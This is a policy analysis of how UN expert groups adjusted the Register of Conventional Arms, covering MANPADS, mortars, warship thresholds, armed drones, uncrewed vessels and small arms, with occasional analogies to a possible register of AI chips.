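The group agreed that including MANPADS "should be treated as an exception" and that governments' legitimate security concerns needed due consideration. This wording made agreement easier because governments could accept MANPADS without accepting that defensive weapons in general belonged in the Register. It also protected the other exclusions, because anyone who later cited MANPADS as a precedent for, say, truck-mounted air-defence missiles could be told that MANPADS were a special case.

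The 2003 group thus never settled whether a portable missile is offensive. It wanted the missiles reported because terrorists might get them, and for that purpose it mattered much less whether they were offensive or defensive. This reason fitted the Register slightly awkwardly, because the Register records deliveries that governments choose to declare, and terrorists do not report theirs. At best, reports on legal sales could help other governments see where large stocks were building up, from which missiles might later be diverted.

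### What the 2003 group turned down

The group discussed much larger changes to the warship category. One option was to lower the threshold for surface ships from 750 to 400 tonnes and perhaps drop the minimum range for the missiles and torpedoes that qualify a smaller vessel. This option would have included mine-layers. Another was to treat submarines separately and lower their threshold to 50 tonnes, which would have brought in midget submarines. A third set the thresholds at 150 tonnes for surface ships and 50 tonnes for submarines and kept the 25 km minimum range.

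Some experts again asked whether these vessels were offensive, defensive or potentially destabilising, and the group made no change. Weight was a poor guide to a vessel's capability, because a midget submarine can be too light to meet a tonnage threshold designed for warships and still be able to sink one. The submarine proposals would have addressed this by giving submarines a separate threshold, which the Register still lacks.

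Proposals to add refuelling and transport aircraft failed again, as did proposals to add helicopters for transport, command and mine-laying. Some experts suggested adding tank transporters and armoured recovery vehicles, also without success. Some people had worried that light tanks might fit neither the battle tank category nor the armoured combat vehicle category, but the experts concluded that every tank already belonged to one or the other, so the text did not need to change.

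Apart from portable anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS), missiles with a range under 25 km, including anti-tank missiles, stayed out of the register. Even a proposal to offer governments a sample form for voluntarily reporting national production did not become a recommendation. The number of governments volunteering production figures had been growing, and 29 did so for 2001.

The group lowered the size threshold for artillery and added portable missiles, and each change had a narrow effect. It did not accept changes that would have added a whole class of support equipment or required governments to agree on what makes a ship threatening. Even so, *Group of Governmental Experts on UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2003), a United Nations press release issued on the group's last day, described this as the first agreement on significant adjustments since 1992.

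### The warship threshold in 2006

The warship proposal succeeded at the next attempt, in 2006. The United Nations' *Fifth Expert Review of Register of Conventional Arms at Headquarters* lists four weeks of meetings in New York for that year's group, one fewer than its predecessor had. The group recommended a threshold of 500 tonnes, which looks like a compromise between the existing 750 and the 400 that experts had discussed at each of the four previous reviews.

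The new threshold applied to both surface ships and submarines, and the missile and torpedo test for smaller vessels did not change. Governments still did not have to report a 450-tonne mine-layer or a midget submarine with short-range torpedoes.

The other six descriptions stayed as the 2003 group had left them. Refuelling and transport aircraft remained outside the Register, the 25 km range for missiles did not change, and national production and holdings still counted only as background information.

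The General Assembly adopted the change on 6 December 2006 by 158 votes to none, with 21 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Transparency in armaments* (2006). Its 1997 resolution on the Register had passed by 155 to none, with 11 abstentions, even though the Register's experts could agree on almost nothing that year. A government that dislikes a change can block it in the expert group and then abstain in the Assembly, where the majority would win anyway.

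### Why 2003?

An outside shock best explains the addition of MANPADS. The same proposal had failed in 2000, and the experts in 2003 explicitly tied their decision to events since then. Governments had argued over whether the missiles were defensive, and they probably would not have put that argument aside without the 2001 programme and the fear of attacks on airliners.

The shock explains much less about mortars. They were not a likely weapon against airliners, and the 75 mm threshold was already close to agreement in 1997. The 2001 programme drew attention to weapons used in African wars, which may have helped. A terrorist shock is also a poor explanation for the 2006 warship threshold, because the ships concerned were mostly naval vessels with guns.

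Regional relevance explains mortars and warships better, since West African officials had raised both at Accra. The 2003 expert group also included members from Ghana, Kenya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa, whereas only Nigeria and South Africa had represented sub-Saharan Africa in 2000. But the argument about African artillery was already familiar in 1997. Relevance therefore explains why the experts chose these weapons, though it explains the timing only if the workshops and the extra African members made that argument harder to ignore.

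Another possibility is that rising participation made governments less afraid of change. The number of reports rose from 84 for 1998 to a record 126 for 2001, which the 2003 group took as a sign that governments valued the Register. Experts then had less reason than in 2000 to worry that changes would drive countries away.

The figures are less impressive when broken down, since about 60 percent of the returns for 2001 were nil returns. The number of Pacific island countries reporting rose from 3 for 1999 to 13 for 2000, largely because the 2000 group had recommended a simplified form for countries with nothing to declare. The categories had not changed, so they do not explain the increase.

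The 2006 review is a more serious problem for this explanation, because the group lowered the warship threshold even though fewer governments had reported. By late July 2003, while the experts were still meeting, 114 governments had reported for the previous year. At about the same point in 2006, 101 had, according to the United Nations report for that year. High participation may have helped in 2003, but it was evidently not necessary for a change.

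The experts also mentioned the ten years of returns now available to them. These showed which regions reported least, which supported the case for covering weapons that mattered there. The returns could not show how many 82 mm mortars countries were trading, because governments had not had to report them. Kervers had said in 1998 that five years of data gave his group an advantage in analysing participation, but his group made no adjustments. The tenth anniversary probably mattered more for the pressure it created than for the data, since a group that had still made no adjustments would have had to explain why.

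The chair's nationality can't explain why the 2003 review succeeded, because Argentina also chaired the failed reviews of 1997 and 2000. García Moritán may have been an unusually good negotiator, but the official reports contain almost nothing about the bargaining. The personnel did not change completely either, since at least seven people sat in both the 2000 and 2003 groups, including experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, Germany and Japan.

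For artillery, the most important change was probably that the expert groups were no longer where states argued over weapons of mass destruction. In 1997 that dispute had blocked an artillery proposal that nobody opposed on its merits. The 2000 group returned the question of weapons of mass destruction to the General Assembly, and the 2003 group recorded no proposal for a category covering them. Neither Egypt nor any other Arab country was in the 2003 group. Iran was, and it joined the consensus.

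This does not fully explain the timing, because Egypt was also absent in 2000 and the adjustments still failed. The official report for that year does not record whether governments again withheld agreement on artillery because of nuclear weapons, or whether concerns about doctrine and participation were enough to prevent it. The 2003 decision may have required both the end of the dispute and pressure from African countries.

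A register of AI chips could have the same problem. Suppose governments agree that a computing threshold is out of date, but one of them will accept a new figure only if the register also covers chips that countries make for their own use. Under a consensus rule, the old threshold would stay. The 75 mm threshold was held up this way for nine years, during which mortars changed little.

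## How were armed drones fitted into categories written for crewed weapons?

In 2003 and 2006, expert groups added mortars and small warships, familiar weapons that had fallen just below a threshold. Armed drones raised a different question, because the Register's descriptions did not specify whether a combat aircraft needed a pilot. Experts began discussing this in 2006 and finished writing drones into both aircraft categories in 2022. Uncrewed boats became important later, and the warship category still does not name them.

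### Drones as missiles

A clause in the Register's missile category had long covered one kind of drone, remotely piloted vehicles that can deliver a warhead at least 25 km away. The 2003 group kept this clause when it split the category to add MANPADS.

The clause fits a drone that flies into its target and explodes, since that is in effect a slow cruise missile, but it fits the American Predator badly. A Predator takes off from a runway, fires missiles that reach roughly 8 km and flies home. The aircraft is not a warhead, and its missiles have too short a range to count. An official looking only at the missile category could have concluded that nobody needed to report a Predator, even though it could attack targets hundreds of kilometres from its base.

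Armed drones fitted better in the combat aircraft category, because its 1992 description did not mention a pilot. In a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of researchers, Bolton and Zwijnenburg (2018) make the same argument about ships. They say the definition of a warship already includes uncrewed vessels because it never mentions a crew. But governments can interpret such an omission either way. The 1992 panel presumably had crewed aircraft in mind, and a government that preferred not to report its drones could have given that as a reason.

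### Reading drones into existing words

According to the United Nations report on the 2016 review, which also summarises the earlier reviews, discussion of armed drones began in the 2006 group. The 2009 group continued the discussion but did not change the category descriptions.

The experts in the 2013 group debated definitions of drones without reaching consensus, two people familiar with the talks told the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. The experts instead recommended that governments report transfers of armed drones under the existing categories for combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

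This reinterpretation required less of the experts than a new definition would have. They had to agree on where armed drones belonged without having to define them, and no category description changed.

The result was also weaker. The Arms Control Association's *UN Experts Call for Drone Reporting* presents the recommendation as a call to report drones, based on the view that the two categories already covered them. In the later, narrower United Nations summary, states that report armed drones do so under those categories. A reluctant government could read that as advice on which line of the form to use if it chose to report drones at all. Even a willing government would enter a drone on the same line as a fighter jet, and readers could tell them apart only if the government added a description.

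The timing may have made new wording harder to agree on in 2013. Governments had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that April, and its scope follows that of the Register on the day the treaty entered into force, which turned out to be in December 2014. A new definition agreed in July 2013 would probably have carried over into the binding treaty, so cautious governments had more reason to resist it than the one agreed in 2016, which came too late to affect the treaty. This is only an inference from the dates.

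### A new title and a new sub-category

The 2016 group, chaired by Paul Beijer of Sweden, included experts from the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. It renamed the fourth category "Combat aircraft and unmanned combat aerial vehicles" and divided it into separate sub-categories for manned and unmanned aircraft. The previous group had been unable to make this change.

A new title requires little more than agreement on a name. It doesn't alter any test, but an official skimming the form can see from it that drones belong there. A sub-category is harder because it needs a full definition, which is where the 2013 group had stalled. The 2016 group made this easier by copying the "designed, equipped or modified" test for crewed aircraft almost word for word. It set no minimum weight, range or payload, so it didn't have to agree on any numbers.

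The wording for drones leaves out the older text's extension to reconnaissance and other specialised versions, so a drone that only carries cameras is not reportable. This limit was sensible if the aim was to cover armed drones, since armies also buy many small drones only for short-range reconnaissance.

The new text also added "manned" to the description of ordinary combat aircraft. Until then, a government could argue that the general wording covered any drone that met the test. Since 2016 a drone has had to qualify under the unmanned sub-category or as a missile. Naming a weapon makes its status clearer but can also narrow a previously open description.

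Some drones are still hard to categorize. Bolton and Zwijnenburg put small armed drones in a grey area. For example, a winged drone that explodes on impact and has a range of 15 km doesn't fly far enough for the missile category. It counts as a combat aircraft only if blowing itself up is a way of "employing" a weapon. That reading is strained, because the description lists missiles, bombs, guns and other things an aircraft fires or drops.

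The 2016 group's documents describe the change inconsistently. Beijer's covering letter calls it a further "expansion" of the Register's scope, while the report treats it as the outcome of proposals for adjustments. It was an adjustment under the Register's usual distinction between the two. Beijer's letter and the Secretary-General's foreword also place the change in category V, the category for attack helicopters.

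Beijer's letter justified the change by the growing volume of international transfers of armed drones. The other proposals before the group did not have that advantage, and most were familiar from earlier reviews:

| Category | Proposals that the 2016 group passed to its successor |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Remove the 16.5-tonne minimum |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Add command, reconnaissance, recovery and bridge-launching vehicles, and tank transporters |
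| Large-calibre artillery | Lower the calibre to 50 or 35 mm and drop "large-calibre" from the title |
| Combat aircraft | Add refuelling, airdrop, command and reconnaissance aircraft |
| Attack helicopters | Name armed drones; add helicopters for troop transport, mine-laying and command |
| Warships | Lower the displacement to 150 tonnes; reduce or remove the range test for missiles and torpedoes |
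| Missiles and launchers | Reduce or remove the range test; add ground-to-air missiles |

As in 2003, the artillery proposal was linked to the treatment of small arms. The experts also noted that a lower calibre would affect the category's focus on weapons that fire indirectly.

### Why helicopter drones waited until 2022

The 2016 group of experts had a finished draft for helicopters, with a new title and separate sub-categories for manned and unmanned aircraft, but did not adopt it, citing limited evidence that countries were transferring armed rotary-wing drones. The group asked its successor to monitor the trade and the technology, and encouraged governments to identify such drones in the comments column of the reporting form. Governments could report these drones under the 2013 interpretation, but the category's description did not mention them.

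The next group had members from 15 countries, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts Concludes Its Work* (2019). It finished in June 2019 and left the title and description of the helicopter category unchanged. The 2022 group, which had 20 experts, agreed to add rotary-wing armed drones. Its chair, Muanpuii Saiawi of India, told the General Assembly's First Committee that moving from discussing a proposal to recommending it by consensus takes time, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 16th meeting* (2022).

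The change took six years, though the model for the text already existed. The delay was deliberate rather than a failure to agree on wording. The 2016 experts had effectively decided that a weapon should be named once countries were trading it, not merely because manufacturers could build it. That rule keeps the Register free of weapons that are never traded. But reviews are three years apart, so a weapon first traded just after a review can go unnamed for several years.

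The 2016 draft also kept the requirement that an attack helicopter have an integrated fire control and aiming system. A large unmanned helicopter with guided missiles would meet this requirement, but a quadcopter that drops a grenade from a simple release mechanism probably would not, so the proposed wording would have left out the cheapest and most common armed rotorcraft.

### Uncrewed vessels

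Some experts in the 2022 group also saw merit in a sub-category for unmanned vessels and submarines lighter than those in the existing description. They expected such craft to enter service around 2025 and thought that attackers could use them against larger warships or undersea cables. The group recommended only that governments report uncrewed vessels that already meet the criteria for warships.

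This resembles the 2013 step for aircraft but achieves much less. The combat aircraft category has no numerical threshold, so once experts accepted that a pilot was unnecessary, most armed fixed-wing drones qualified. A vessel counts as a warship only if it meets the tonnage threshold or carries weapons with a range of at least 25 km. A five-tonne boat full of explosives does neither, whether or not it has a crew.

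García García and colleagues assessed how large this gap was in a 2025 study for UNIDIR. They searched public sources from 2019 to 2024 for military development programmes and attacks, and excluded incidents they could not verify. They found 60 programmes in 17 countries, mostly in Asia, Europe and North America, and 43 attacks, all but two of them in the Black Sea or the Red Sea.

Most of the vessels known to be armed displaced between one and ten tonnes, far below the 500-tonne threshold, and their missiles had ranges under 11 km. The study names one that qualifies as a warship, the Turkish Marlin, which has fired a missile with a range of 40 to 50 km. A government that exported a Marlin should therefore report it, but readers of the return would know that the vessel had no crew only if the government filled in the description column.

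The study has limits, some of which its authors acknowledge. The list of programmes is not exhaustive, and for 53 percent of the underwater vessels, the researchers could not establish whether they carried weapons. The count of attacks is also somewhat unclear, because the researchers describe the 43 as offensive actions by armed vessels but later say that 74 percent of the incidents involved armed vessels. The conclusion about the threshold doesn't depend on the exact number of attacks, though, because the gap between 10 and 500 tonnes is so wide.

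Most programmes were for underwater vessels, but surface vessels carried out nearly all the attacks. A description based on the attacks so far would therefore focus on explosive motorboats and might be a poor fit for the vessels navies are developing now.

### Four options for the 2024–2025 group

García García and her co-authors wrote for the expert group that was then meeting, and set out four options:

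| Option | Objection in the study |
|---|---|
| Keep the warship thresholds, but ask governments explicitly to report uncrewed vessels that meet them | Would add almost no information, since hardly any armed uncrewed vessel qualifies |
| Lower the thresholds to match armed uncrewed vessels | Unlikely to win consensus, because it would add crewed coastal patrol boats and make reporting more work |
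| Change the category's title and add a sub-category with its own tests | None specific to this option |
| Create a new category for armed uncrewed vessels | Unlikely, given that the experts had put aerial drones in existing categories |

The sub-category looks the most practical because it follows the precedent of both aircraft categories and leaves the rules for crewed ships unchanged. It would still be harder to write than the aircraft versions. The 2016 group could copy an existing test that contained no number, but copying the warship test would carry over its 500-tonne threshold, so experts would have to devise and agree on a new criterion.

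García García and colleagues also discuss an objection to any of these changes, which is that the Register mainly records trade and so would give only a partial picture of the spread of uncrewed vessels even if every government complied. For example, the United States bought its large Orca underwater vessel from Boeing, a US company, so the purchase wouldn't count as an international transfer however the Register described warships. Non-state groups often use converted speedboats or fishing boats, which wouldn't appear as warships in any country's export figures.

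The 2024–2025 review produced little visible change. In March 2026, several months after the Assembly had acted on the group's report, UNODA still listed the sixth category as "Warships" and listed no eighth category, so the experts had adopted neither a new title for uncrewed vessels nor a separate category for them. The wording beneath the title could still have changed, but García García and her colleagues had already judged a large cut in the tonnage threshold unlikely to win consensus.

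The Assembly's resolution 80/28 relies on the expert reports for the details of what governments should report. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the formal letter asking governments for their returns, quotes a passage telling them to report on the basis of the founding resolutions and the recommendations in successive reports. Reporting on national production and military holdings remains voluntary. The Assembly now "calls upon" governments in a position to do so to supply this information, whereas in 1991 it only "invited" them, but the request still has a lower status than the one for exports and imports.

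If the next group of experts applies the 2016 rule about evidence of actual transfers, it could decline to add uncrewed vessels for lack of evidence that reporting would have supplied. García García and colleagues had trouble finding good data on the trade in these vessels, partly because governments don't systematically report it. Aerial drones posed the same problem, but large armed drones are easy to photograph at an airfield, and their sale tends to attract attention. A small boat that can carry explosives or a survey sensor is much easier to miss.

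### How long each system waited

The delays look long when measured from the first notable use in combat. The United States began firing missiles from Predators in Afghanistan in October 2001. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from modified hobby quadcopters in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. Houthi forces in Yemen damaged a Saudi frigate in January 2017 with a boat that American officers described as remotely controlled.

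| System | Early combat use | Experts apply existing wording | Description names it | Delay until named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing armed drones | 2001 | 2013 | 2016 | 15 years |
| Rotary-wing armed drones | 2016 | 2013 | 2022 | 6 years |
| Armed uncrewed vessels | 2017 | 2022, if they meet the warship tests | Category title unchanged in March 2026 | At least 11 years if the next review, due to finish in 2028, adds them |

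These figures partly overstate how slow the Register was, because it records trade and not use. UNODA's *El comercio de armas notificado en el mundo* (2023), a Spanish-language guide for officials, explains that a country sending equipment to its own forces abroad makes no international transfer. American Predators in Afghanistan were therefore not reportable, however the categories were worded. Britain began flying American-built Reaper drones there in 2007, and counting from that sale reduces the delay for fixed-wing drones to nine years.

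Nine years is still three full review cycles. That delay is also harder to excuse than the one for rotary-wing drones, which the 2016 experts could say few countries were trading. The 2013 interpretation shortened the delay for fixed-wing drones by three years but left the weapon unnamed. The quadcopters and the Houthi boat are weaker starting points for a comparison because neither was a military export from one government to another.

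### Can a weight threshold catch a light weapon?

Displacement has always been an indirect measure of how dangerous a ship is. It works well enough for crewed warships because a bigger hull can carry more weapons, fuel and sailors, and so can do more damage further from home. Small missile boats were already an exception in 1992, which is why they qualify through their weapons.

The link between a vessel's size and the damage it can do is even weaker for explosive uncrewed boats, which need no room for a crew and only have to make the journey once. The damage depends on the explosive charge, the guidance and how many boats attack together. Another hundred tonnes of hull would mostly make the boat an easier target. In both the Black Sea and the Red Sea, fairly simple craft have hit much larger ships, including warships.

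The threshold would have to be extremely low to catch these boats. The 150 tonnes that experts considered in 2016 would still exclude most of the armed vessels in the UNIDIR study. Including all those in the one-to-ten-tonne range would require a threshold of one tonne, down from the present 500. Readers of the returns would then have trouble finding the dangerous boats among the ordinary patrol craft.

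Another approach would follow the missile category, which is based on how far a weapon can carry a warhead. Some uncrewed vessels can travel more than 1,000 km. A sub-category could cover uncrewed vessels of any weight that are "designed, equipped or modified" to deliver an explosive charge at least 25 km away. The missile category's existing clause on remotely piloted vehicles might already cover some of these boats, since "vehicle" does not necessarily mean an aircraft. But this is a literal reading, and governments could reasonably object that a boat does not have the characteristics of a rocket or cruise missile.

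A range test would separate an explosive boat from a police boat, but applying it would still require a judgement about the vessel's purpose. Customers can often choose the equipment on an uncrewed vessel, according to an industry analyst cited by García García and colleagues. An exporter could therefore ship the hull without explosives as a "survey vessel", and the buyer could arm it later. The test would also miss a reusable boat with a machine gun or short-range missiles, unless the experts wrote an alternative test for its weapons.

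A register of AI accelerators would have a similar problem if its only threshold were for the performance of each chip. A buyer can connect many chips that each fall below the threshold, and other governments may care about their combined computing power. Lowering the threshold for boats or chips brings in more small items without measuring what they can do together.

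## Why are small arms still not an eighth category?

Experts could put drones with aircraft and mortars with artillery, but rifles and pistols would need an eighth category, the first ever added to the Register. Expert groups have discussed adding one at every review since 2000 without agreeing to it. Instead, they have given small arms and light weapons ("small arms" for short) a separate status and gradually strengthened it.

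### Voluntary information, 2003–2013

The 2003 group had a weak basis for asking every government to report small arms. In the 2001 programme of action against the illicit trade, governments had agreed only to encourage regions to develop voluntary transparency measures. But some governments were already sending small arms figures to the UN with their returns, and the group mostly approved this practice in its recommendation.

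The wording was very cautious. According to the United Nations report on that review, "interested Member States in a position to do so" could provide additional information on small arms transfers, "where appropriate and on a voluntary basis". The group limited this to weapons made or modified to military specifications and intended for military use, which left out hunting rifles, for example. Governments could use the reporting methods and definitions of their own regional organisations. That saved work, but figures from two regions might not be comparable. (A few light weapons, namely MANPADS and mortars of at least 75 mm, gained full status that year through the existing categories.)

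In 2006 the next group agreed on a standard form. It has six lines for small arms, including pistols, assault rifles and light machine guns, and seven for light weapons, such as heavy machine guns, grenade launchers, portable anti-tank missile launchers and mortars under 75 mm. The columns are the same as on the main form for tanks and aircraft, such as the number of items and the other country involved. Governments that don't want to give this detail can enter one total for small arms and another for light weapons. According to a footnote, the list does not define either term.

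The form was optional, and the information still counted as background, but Holtom (2008), in *Transparency in Transfers of Small Arms and Light Weapons*, a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, called the result a "virtual eighth category". He explained that it was not a real one because the Assembly "requested" data on the seven categories but only "invited" data on small arms. Reporting is voluntary in both cases, but diplomats consider a request more politically binding.

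The 2009 and 2013 groups did not reach consensus on making small arms a full category. Both recommended asking governments whether the lack of a main category for small arms had made the Register less relevant and affected their decisions to report. The UN General Assembly repeated this question in its 2013 resolution and continued to invite governments to provide information on small arms, using the 2006 form "or by any other methods they deem appropriate".

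Only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union answered the UN's request for views between 2013 and 2015. No African government replied, although supporters of an eighth category mentioned Africa more than any other region. Some experts in the 2016 group thought the response was too limited to rely on and wanted to wait for a new questionnaire. Others replied that expert groups had discussed the subject for 16 years and that repeated consultations had already confirmed its relevance.

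### The case for an eighth category

Supporters first point to the number of people these weapons kill. In October 2025 Guinea-Bissau, speaking for nine Portuguese-speaking countries, told the General Assembly's First Committee that an estimated 270,000 people or more were murdered with small arms in 2024. It put deaths in armed conflict at about 200,000, according to the machine-generated record by UN Transcripts. Belize, speaking for the 14 members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) in 2022, said illegal firearms accounted for more than 70 percent of homicides in the region.

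A second argument for adding small arms is that a government with no tanks or warships, whose main worry is rifles crossing its borders, learns little from the existing categories and may see no reason to report. African officials made this point at the 2002 workshops, and Senegal has been particularly firm. IANSA (2022), a small arms campaign network, reports that Senegal told the First Committee that the Register should "imperatively" include small arms.

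The Register covers authorised trade, whereas much of the killing involves illegal weapons. Supporters of an eighth category reply that legally traded weapons often end up in the illicit trade. The United Nations report on the 2016 review records the view that openness about legal transfers was necessary because people could divert those weapons. If a country with 10,000 soldiers imported 60,000 assault rifles, its neighbours would have good reason to ask where the extra rifles were going, but they would first need to know about the import.

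This argument works better for some regions than others. CARICOM says its members don't manufacture or export small arms and don't import them on a large scale, so their returns would be short. The Caribbean's problem is trafficking, and a pistol that a smuggler buys in a foreign shop and hides in a shipping container would not appear in any government's return. African countries have more to gain, since military rifles have reached many armed groups there. In the same 2022 debate, the African Group said most of the small arms in illicit circulation on the continent came from outside it.

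Many governments want action on small arms, but fewer have specifically asked for an eighth category in the Register. At the 2002 workshop in Lima, Caribbean officials wanted more openness about small arms but were flexible about whether it came through the Register or another instrument. According to the United Nations record, the African Group's 2022 statement focused on the programme of action and an agreement on tracing illegal weapons, and did not mention the Register.

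The claim that a small arms category would bring more countries into the Register is untested. African participation fell from 17 countries in its best years, 2001 and 2003, to an average of one a year for 2012–2015, even though the small arms form had existed since 2006. The option to report these weapons was evidently not enough to keep African governments reporting. A full category might have attracted more of them, because it would have put more pressure on exporters to report what they sold to Africa. But it would not have given governments the staff or records they needed to report, which many of them lacked.

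### The case against

Opponents have several arguments, and it is often hard to tell which governments made them. The report on the 2016 review describes the debate in detail but does not attribute the views to anyone, using phrases such as "the view was noted".

Some experts objected that the seven categories cover weapons indispensable for offensive operations, and that adding small arms would make the list less coherent. Rifles are used more in civil wars and crime than in invasions. Others replied that the Register's purpose is to identify excessive and destabilising build-ups of conventional arms, whatever a particular weapon's characteristics. The objection would have been stronger before 2003, because by 2016 the Register had covered 82 mm mortars and portable anti-aircraft missiles for over a decade, and both had been added for reasons other than their role in a large offensive.

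The reporting burden is a more practical problem. A defence ministry usually knows how many tanks it bought in a year, but rifles and pistols may also go to police forces, prison services and private dealers. Holtom's survey of governments found that they compiled their small arms figures from customs records, arms companies and several public agencies. Germany and at least five other countries based their export figures only on licences, which record permitted sales rather than deliveries. Exporters and importers could also classify the same weapons differently. Jamaica and Poland reported the same transfer under different headings of the form, and Poland and Hungary did the same with another.

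An eighth category would also make it harder to file a nil return, the simplest kind of report, because many small countries import no major weapons but do buy rifles or pistols for their police and soldiers. The 2016 experts weighed this risk against the gain in relevance, as the 2000 group had done for lower thresholds. Neither group had a good estimate of either effect.

Some governments also worry about security. In a country whose army is mostly infantry, a list of rifle imports may reveal more about its strength than a list of tanks would. The 2016 group considered whether such concerns would stop some governments from reporting their small arms. One answer was that governments already leave sensitive items out of their reports on the seven categories, and that an incomplete report still builds more confidence than none. This is reasonable for a voluntary register, but it means that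 an eighth category might remain blank for the countries that neighbours worry about most.

Other international arrangements already deal with small arms. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe have exchanged annual figures on them since 2002. The Arms Trade Treaty covers the Register's seven categories plus small arms, and its members filed their first annual reports in 2016. In October 2025 the Russian delegate called the 2001 programme of action essentially the only specialised global document on the illicit trade in these weapons.

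Supporters see the overlap as a reason to add the category, since the Register now lags behind the agreements it inspired. The programme of action does not produce an annual public count of legal sales, and the treaty binds only its members. Treaty members already have to compile small arms figures and can send the same ones to the Register, so duplication is a fairly weak objection for them. It is a stronger objection for a country outside the treaty that would have to collect the figures for the Register alone.

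Some governments were more concerned about other gaps. An eighth category would extend the imbalance between importers and producers to rifles, since a country that armed its soldiers from its own factory would not be asked to report those rifles. The 2016 group also considered raising the status of national production, but reporting it remained voluntary, as it did for small arms. Egypt's demand that the Register cover weapons of mass destruction, which had blocked change in 1997, still had supporters. In November 2013 one delegation complained in the First Committee that the Register should have been a first step towards openness about all armaments, "in particular nuclear weapons", according to the United Nations record. By agreeing to an eighth category, governments with these priorities would have given up leverage for the changes they wanted.

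The last objection is that others might use a new category outside the register. Some of the 2016 experts urged caution because people had long used the seven categories for other purposes. Others pointed out that the Security Council had used the definitions in arms embargoes only twice and could choose which categories to include. Russia is the only major exporter whose position is clear from the recent public record. It cited embargoes in 2025 when it questioned a wider scope, though it did not single out small arms.

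Holtom found that China, Russia and the United States, all major exporters, supplied no background information on small arms for 2003–2006. This does not prove that they opposed an eighth category, since a government may support one in principle but lack the figures. But Holtom thought the category could not be created until major exporters, and more governments in the regions these weapons harm most, showed that they were willing to report.

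### How seven-plus-one differs from a category

The 2016 group compromised on a "seven-plus-one formula". Governments report small arms in parallel with the seven categories, but on the separate form from 2006 rather than as an eighth category on the main form. The group recommended that the Secretary-General appeal to governments "in a position to do so" to use the formula on a trial basis until the next review.

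So the trial changed the status of the information but not its content. The Secretary-General explained in his foreword to the report that the formula would replace the practice of reporting small arms as background information. Small arms would now rank somewhere between the seven categories and voluntary data such as national production.

The wording of the 2022 resolution, in which the United Nations General Assembly dealt with all three kinds of information, shows the difference:

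| | Seven categories | Small arms | National production and military holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Assembly does | "Calls upon" governments to report | "Emphasizes that it is important" to report | "Invites" governments to report |
| Who should report | All member states | Those "in a position to do so" | Those "in a position to do so" |
| How to report | Online tool | Online tool or optional form | Reference form or any other method |
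| Does a transfer or purchase rule out a nil return for the seven categories? | Yes | No | No |

The phrase "in a position to do so" matters more than the choice of verb. It could refer to governments that lack records, but each government decides for itself whether it is in a position to report, and one that has excellent records but prefers not to share them can decide that it is not. The verbs have also become a less reliable guide, since the Assembly now uses "calls upon" for national production and holdings too.

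The last row of the table has the largest practical effect. If a country imports 5,000 assault rifles and no major weapons, it can truthfully file a nil return for the seven categories and leave the small arms form blank. A reader who sees only the nil return might think the country imported no weapons. If small arms were an eighth category, the country could not truthfully file a nil return.

Official guidance makes the difference look smaller than it is. On its web page about the Register, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs writes that member states "are requested" to report transfers in the seven categories "as well as small arms and light weapons". In a Spanish-language guide, it lists the equipment under the heading "7+1". An official who relied on either could easily conclude that small arms had the same status as tanks. The Assembly didn't agree to that, though the wording may be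 useful if it leads more governments to report.

### From trial to routine

The 2016 group intended the response to the trial, together with a questionnaire, to help the next group decide whether to create an eighth category. In the questionnaire, governments could answer "yes", "no" or "undecided" on whether they favoured one. The group did not specify how many governments would have to use the form, or answer "yes", for the trial to count as a success.

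The 2019 group recommended that governments continue to report small arms in parallel, rather than creating an eighth category. A United Nations press release called this "a milestone in the history of the Register". The group's members included Senegal, South Africa, China, Russia and the United States. In the UN draft resolution that followed, the Assembly used the seven-plus-one formula without calling it a trial, emphasised the importance of reporting small arms, and decided "to adapt the scope of the Register" in line with the group's recommendations.

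Adapting the Register's scope to match the recommendations did not make small arms an eighth category, because the recommendations were for parallel reporting. The 2019 change still helped supporters, because they no longer had to defend an experiment that the next review might end.

In 2022 the experts agreed on a description of small arms and light weapons. Until then, governments had used the 2006 form, which expressly did not define either term, or definitions in other agreements. The Arms Trade Treaty's reporting guide, for example, has an annex of UN descriptions of these weapons, starting with the one in the tracing agreement. A shared description should help exporters and importers report the same weapons, although they could still use different records.

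The 2022 group recommended using the description under the seven-plus-one formula, so it appears below the seven categories rather than among them. Small arms therefore have a description but still no category, whereas governments could report fixed-wing drones in an existing category three years before the experts agreed on a description. The lack of a description had been one practical obstacle to an eighth category, and since 2022 the disagreement has been mostly political.

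The 2024–2025 group renewed the recommendation on small arms in paragraph 127 of its report, A/80/121, and resolution 80/28 followed that autumn. Nine years after the trial began, the formula was still in use and the Register still had seven categories.

### A step or a substitute?

In 2016 the Secretary-General called the formula "a step towards the goal of including small arms as an eighth category". Paul Beijer, the group's chair, wrote a little more cautiously of progress towards "a possible inclusion". The status of small arms has risen since then. The formula is no longer a trial, and the weapons have an agreed description. In 2013 the Assembly only invited governments to report small arms, but it now emphasises that reporting them is important.

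But some of the experts who negotiated the seven-plus-one formula already considered it a satisfactory final arrangement. They argued that it was more appropriate than an eighth category because it kept the seven categories for offensive weapons. Supporters of an eighth category could accept the formula as temporary while opponents could accept it as permanent, which helps explain how the group reached the consensus it needed.

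That same ambiguity makes it hard to go further. Opponents have no reason to give up an arrangement that suits them, and supporters can't easily threaten to abandon it because they would lose what they have gained. Each improvement also slightly weakens the case for a full category. A government that wants to report its rifles properly can now use an agreed description and an official form, and its figures no longer count as background information.

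Holtom wrote in 2008 that the voluntary arrangement could become a substitute for an eighth category, and on the evidence so far, it has. Three expert groups have met since the trial began, and each has kept or refined the formula without turning it into a category. The formula could still lead to one, since the experts have taken a long time over much smaller changes. But a future group would need every member to agree, and Russia, which has doubts about a wider Register, has often been a member.

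Negotiators of a chip register might be tempted by a similar compromise, such as putting a disputed group of chips on an optional form and promising to decide its status later. The small arms trial had no agreed measure of success, so even a full set of results could not have settled the argument.

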